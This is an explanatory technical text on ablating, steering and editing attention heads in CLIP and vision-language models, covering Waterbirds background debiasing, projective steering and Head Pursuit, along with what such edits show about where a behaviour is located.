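Waterbirds is a dataset of images made by pasting waterbirds and landbirds cut from photographs onto water or land backgrounds. A model that relies on the background tends to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Researchers therefore measure accuracy for each of the four combinations of bird and background and focus mainly on the lowest.

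In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues tried to remove CLIP's reliance on image backgrounds without any training. The TextSpan algorithm had already produced a list of text descriptions for each late head. One head's list starts with places such as the Arizona desert and Alberta, and another's with "Urban park greenery" and "Cozy home interior". The researchers read the lists, labelled each head's role by hand, and decided which roles counted as background. They then mean-ablated the direct effects of every head labelled "geolocation" or "image-location".

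| Accuracy on Waterbirds | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, untouched | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Worst group, location heads ablated | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Worst group, best of five random sets | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Overall, untouched | 76.7% | 73.1% | 77.0% |
| Overall, location heads ablated | 83.8% | 84.2% | 84.1% |

The best-known result is the rise in worst-group accuracy from 48% to 73% in ViT-L-14. But worst-group accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the background, since ablating ten random heads raised it by ten points in the best of five tries. In ViT-B-16, ablating the location heads raised it by only five points more than ablating the best random set.

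A more direct test is to measure how much accuracy on the same kind of bird still depends on the background. The next table, calculated from the four groups' accuracies, shows how many points the model loses when the background doesn't match the bird.

| Points lost to a mismatched background | Waterbirds: before | after | Landbirds: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 22.6 | −1.1 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
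| ViT-L-14 | 26.9 | 14.3 | 47.1 | 22.0 |
| ViT-H-14 | 32.6 | 19.0 | 25.4 | 10.1 |

The loss shrinks in all six cases, as expected if these heads carry background information. Much of it remains in five of them, so other components must carry background information too. ViT-H-14 also becomes 7.5 points less accurate on waterbirds over water, but this may not be a side effect, because the background had been helping the model with those pictures.

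Later work replaced the hand labelling. Balasubramanian and colleagues used a scoring function to pick, in each of their image encoders, the ten components most associated with location but not with the bird's class. Setting these to their means significantly raised worst-group accuracy in every model, and also raised average accuracy. *Debiasing CLIP* finds the heads that push predictions away from the right answer in the worst-performing group and mean-ablates them. It also strengthens the heads that carry the class, by doubling the part of their output that lies along certain class directions. Setting the background heads' outputs to zero worked just as well as setting them to the mean.

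### Heads that lower performance

Removing a head can improve a model even if nobody has first identified what the head encodes. Lin and colleagues tried 144 single-head demotions in a Chinese-language CLIP and measured mean recall, which averages how often the right picture is among the first one, five or ten results for a caption. The best demotion raised mean recall by 1.2 points, and the worst lowered it by 3.7. Ranking heads by the size of the change without its sign would therefore mix helpful heads with harmful ones.

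The best of 144 results on the same 1,000 pictures will look somewhat better than it is. Many heads had almost no effect. None in the first two layers changed recall by more than 0.3 points, so the signs of their scores may be noise. A better test was to demote all the heads whose individual demotion had helped at the same time. This raised recall by 2.6 points on the pictures used to choose the heads and by 1.5 points on a separate test set, from 81.1% to 82.6%.

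Whether demoting heads helps or hurts also depends on the task. Lin and colleagues used automatic searches to find better combinations of heads to demote, with ordinary photographs as examples. One search, a genetic algorithm, found combinations containing 28 to 40% of the heads, so the heads that are better suppressed are not a small group. In an English CLIP model, demoting the chosen heads raised the share of captions matched to the right picture from 74.8% to 77.4% on natural images, but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% on pictures of code, calculations and Chinese text.

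This is to be expected from the covariance formula for mean ablation, which depends on the images and answers in the test set. A head that is "harmful" on one test set may therefore not be harmful on another.

### Projective steering

Projective steering strengthens heads instead of removing them. Stöhr and colleagues applied it to the heads that their patching and ablation experiments had identified as necessary for questions about directions: one head in Gemma3-4B, seven in Ministral3-3B and twelve in InternVL3.5-4B. For each head they calculated two vectors from half of the picture pairs. The first is the head's mean output, $\mu$. The second, $v$, is the head's average output for one answer (say, "left") minus its average output for the opposite answer, scaled to length 1. They then changed the head's output $h$ on the other half of the pairs:

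$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,\langle h-\mu,\,v\rangle\,v$$

The inner product $\langle h-\mu,v\rangle$ measures how far the head's output is from its mean along the direction that separates the two answers. The update multiplies this distance by $1+\alpha$ and leaves every other direction unchanged. At $\alpha=-1$ the distance becomes zero, which is mean ablation restricted to one direction, so steering with a positive $\alpha$ is roughly mean ablation in reverse. Stöhr and colleagues used $\alpha=2.75$ for all models and datasets, which makes the distance 3.75 times as large. They chose this value on the training half, and calculated $\mu$ and $v$ separately for image and text tokens.

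The effect of this steering method depends on the picture. If the head's output favours "left", steering makes it favour "left" more strongly, and if the output is close to its mean, steering hardly changes it. Most earlier steering methods add a fixed vector, which pushes the model towards the same answer for every picture.

| | Gemma3-4B | Ministral3-3B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before steering | 69.4% | 85% | 96.5% |
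| Average gain (points) | 7.9 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Range over the 12 datasets | −0.1 to 18.8 | −2.3 to 21.3 | −0.4 to 13.4 |
| Average gain with random heads | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The gains vary widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. InternVL already answered every question correctly on ten of the twelve, so its whole gain comes from the other two. On photographs of one object above or below another, its accuracy rose from 62.7% to 76.1%. Gemma gained nothing on front-or-behind questions, which it answers at chance level. Stöhr and colleagues suggest that the steered head has no clear leaning on these questions, so steering has nothing to amplify.

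The random control shows that the choice of heads matters, although Stöhr and colleagues drew the random heads from the whole decoder rather than from the same layers as the steered heads.

They conclude that researchers should choose heads to steer by their causal effect and not only by whether a probe can decode the answer from them. Their experiments don't test this directly, because they compared projective steering with the fixed-vector method on the same heads. The fixed vector had almost no benefit, which is good evidence for their steering rule but little evidence for their way of choosing heads. A direct test would apply projective steering to heads chosen by a probe.

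#### Effects on other questions

Stöhr and colleagues also steered the same heads on yes-or-no questions from three general benchmarks, excluding questions about directions. The table shows the average change in F1, a score that accounts for both wrong and missed "yes" answers.

| Change in F1 (points) | Gemma3-4B | Ministral3-3B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
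| GQA | −0.3 | −1.9 | −1.7 |
| VQAv2 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

The losses are minor for a practical tool, though the paper's summary slightly overstates the result by describing the method as causing no degradation. In the worst single case, InternVL lost 4.4 points. Steering random heads changed these scores by only about 0.1 points on average, so the direction heads seem to matter somewhat for other questions about pictures as well.

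### Editing heads chosen without ablation

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) edited heads they chose without running any ablations. They scored each head by how well the words for a concept describe its outputs. For colours, they took the vectors for colour words from the model's output matrix and used an algorithm called matching pursuit to rebuild the head's outputs from them. The algorithm picks the word that best fits the outputs over the whole dataset, recalculates the best mixture of the words picked so far, and repeats, typically 50 times. The head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that the mixture reproduces.

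They then multiplied the whole output of the highest-scoring heads by −1 to suppress the concept, or by 5 to promote it. The main test used captions by LLaVA-NeXT-7B and changed 8, 16 or 32 heads (roughly 1 to 3% of the total). The table gives the results for 16 heads as a fraction of the unmodified model's. CIDEr measures caption quality by comparing a caption with ones written by people.

| | Flipped: concept words | Flipped: caption quality | Amplified: concept words | Amplified: caption quality |
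|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Sentiments | 0.10 | 0.98 | 4.97 | 0.90 |
| Quantities | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.93 |
| Random heads, median for each concept | 1.03 to 1.32 | 0.99 | 0.88 to 1.02 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The random heads came from the same layers, which makes this a better control than the one for projective steering. For colours and sentiments, even eight heads were enough to remove most of the concept's words.

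In an image-classification experiment, flipping heads chosen for handwritten digits also reduced accuracy on house numbers and on traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. Flipping heads chosen for one kind of satellite image also affected performance on another kind. The damage followed the content of the pictures more closely than it would have if the heads had only mattered for image classification in general.

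The effects were less specific in other models when the edits were larger. In Gemma3-12B, flipping eight colour heads cut colour words to 0.33 times their usual number, while flipping random heads had little effect. Flipping 32 colour heads left colour words at 1.06 times their usual number, while flipping 32 random heads cut them to 0.27. But the random flips also cut caption quality to a quarter of its usual level, so the drop in colour words is weak evidence of a specific effect on colour.

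Flipping a head is also a stronger intervention than ablating it. Suppose a colour word leads its nearest rival by 3 logits and a head contributes 2 of them. Setting the head to zero leaves a lead of 1, so the word stays in the caption. Flipping the head changes its contribution from 2 to −2, so the word falls 1 logit behind its rival. Basile and colleagues therefore show that flipping these heads can suppress colour words, but not that the model needs the heads to produce them.

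The way the heads are selected also makes success more likely. Amplifying a head whose output resembles the vectors for colour words will tend to raise those words' scores. The effect isn't guaranteed, because Basile and colleagues scored the heads on image patches, and the words appear later, in the caption. But the method clearly favours heads that promote the concept's words over heads that determine which word is correct. When they amplified the quantity heads, one caption changed from two women walking dogs to three people walking two dogs. The new caption contained more numbers, but at least one of the two captions probably gives the wrong number of walkers.

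### What a successful edit is evidence for

Successful steering shows that a component can influence the behaviour, which is weaker than showing that the untouched model relies on it. In an invented model, a head adds 0.4 to the right answer's margin on every picture, and the rest of the model adds either 1 or −1 at random. Accuracy is 50% with the head and 50% without it, because the rest always outweighs it. Multiplying the head's signal by 3.75 raises its contribution to 1.5, and accuracy becomes 100%. The head contains useful information that later layers can read, but it had never decided an answer. (Ablation would still reveal its contribution if the researcher measured the logit difference.)

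An edit may also work just as well on other components. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined edits that make a language model more truthful, starting with one that changes 16 heads. It then picked 24 heads at random and searched for the best edit to each one alone. Five of these single-head edits worked as well as the 16-head edit, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. Truthfulness is very unlikely to be located in each of five unrelated heads, so a successful edit to one of them is not evidence that truthfulness is located there.

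This objection is strongest when the researcher optimises the edit, because a search with enough freedom can use almost any head to inject a signal that the head never normally carries. Projective steering is much more restricted. Its direction comes from a difference of averages, it uses one strength for every dataset, and it can only enlarge a difference that the head already shows. Its success is therefore better evidence about the head's own signal. But the same restriction makes its random control less conclusive, because an optimised edit to some of those random heads might have worked. Mean ablation of CLIP's location heads allows even less freedom, since the only real choice is which heads to remove.

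*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit does not show whether success grows with the strength of the attribution, whether editing that component is necessary, or whether it is the best place to edit. Stöhr and colleagues have some evidence on the first question. Ablating Ministral's top head removed about 30% of the logit difference, and steering that head alone raised accuracy by 4.2 points, well over half of the gain from steering all seven heads. Ablating InternVL's top head removed about 20%, but steering it alone raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.

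Larger sets of heads also gave mixed results. Steering enough heads to account for 99% of the logit difference, rather than 90%, took 23 heads in Ministral and 48 in InternVL and brought no further improvement in either model. In Gemma, the same change raised the gain to 13.3 points but lowered VQAv2 accuracy by 2.5 points. Gemma's additional heads add little to the set's measured necessity, yet strengthening them helps considerably. Ranking heads by necessity therefore helps choose which ones to steer, but it doesn't reliably predict how much steering them will help.
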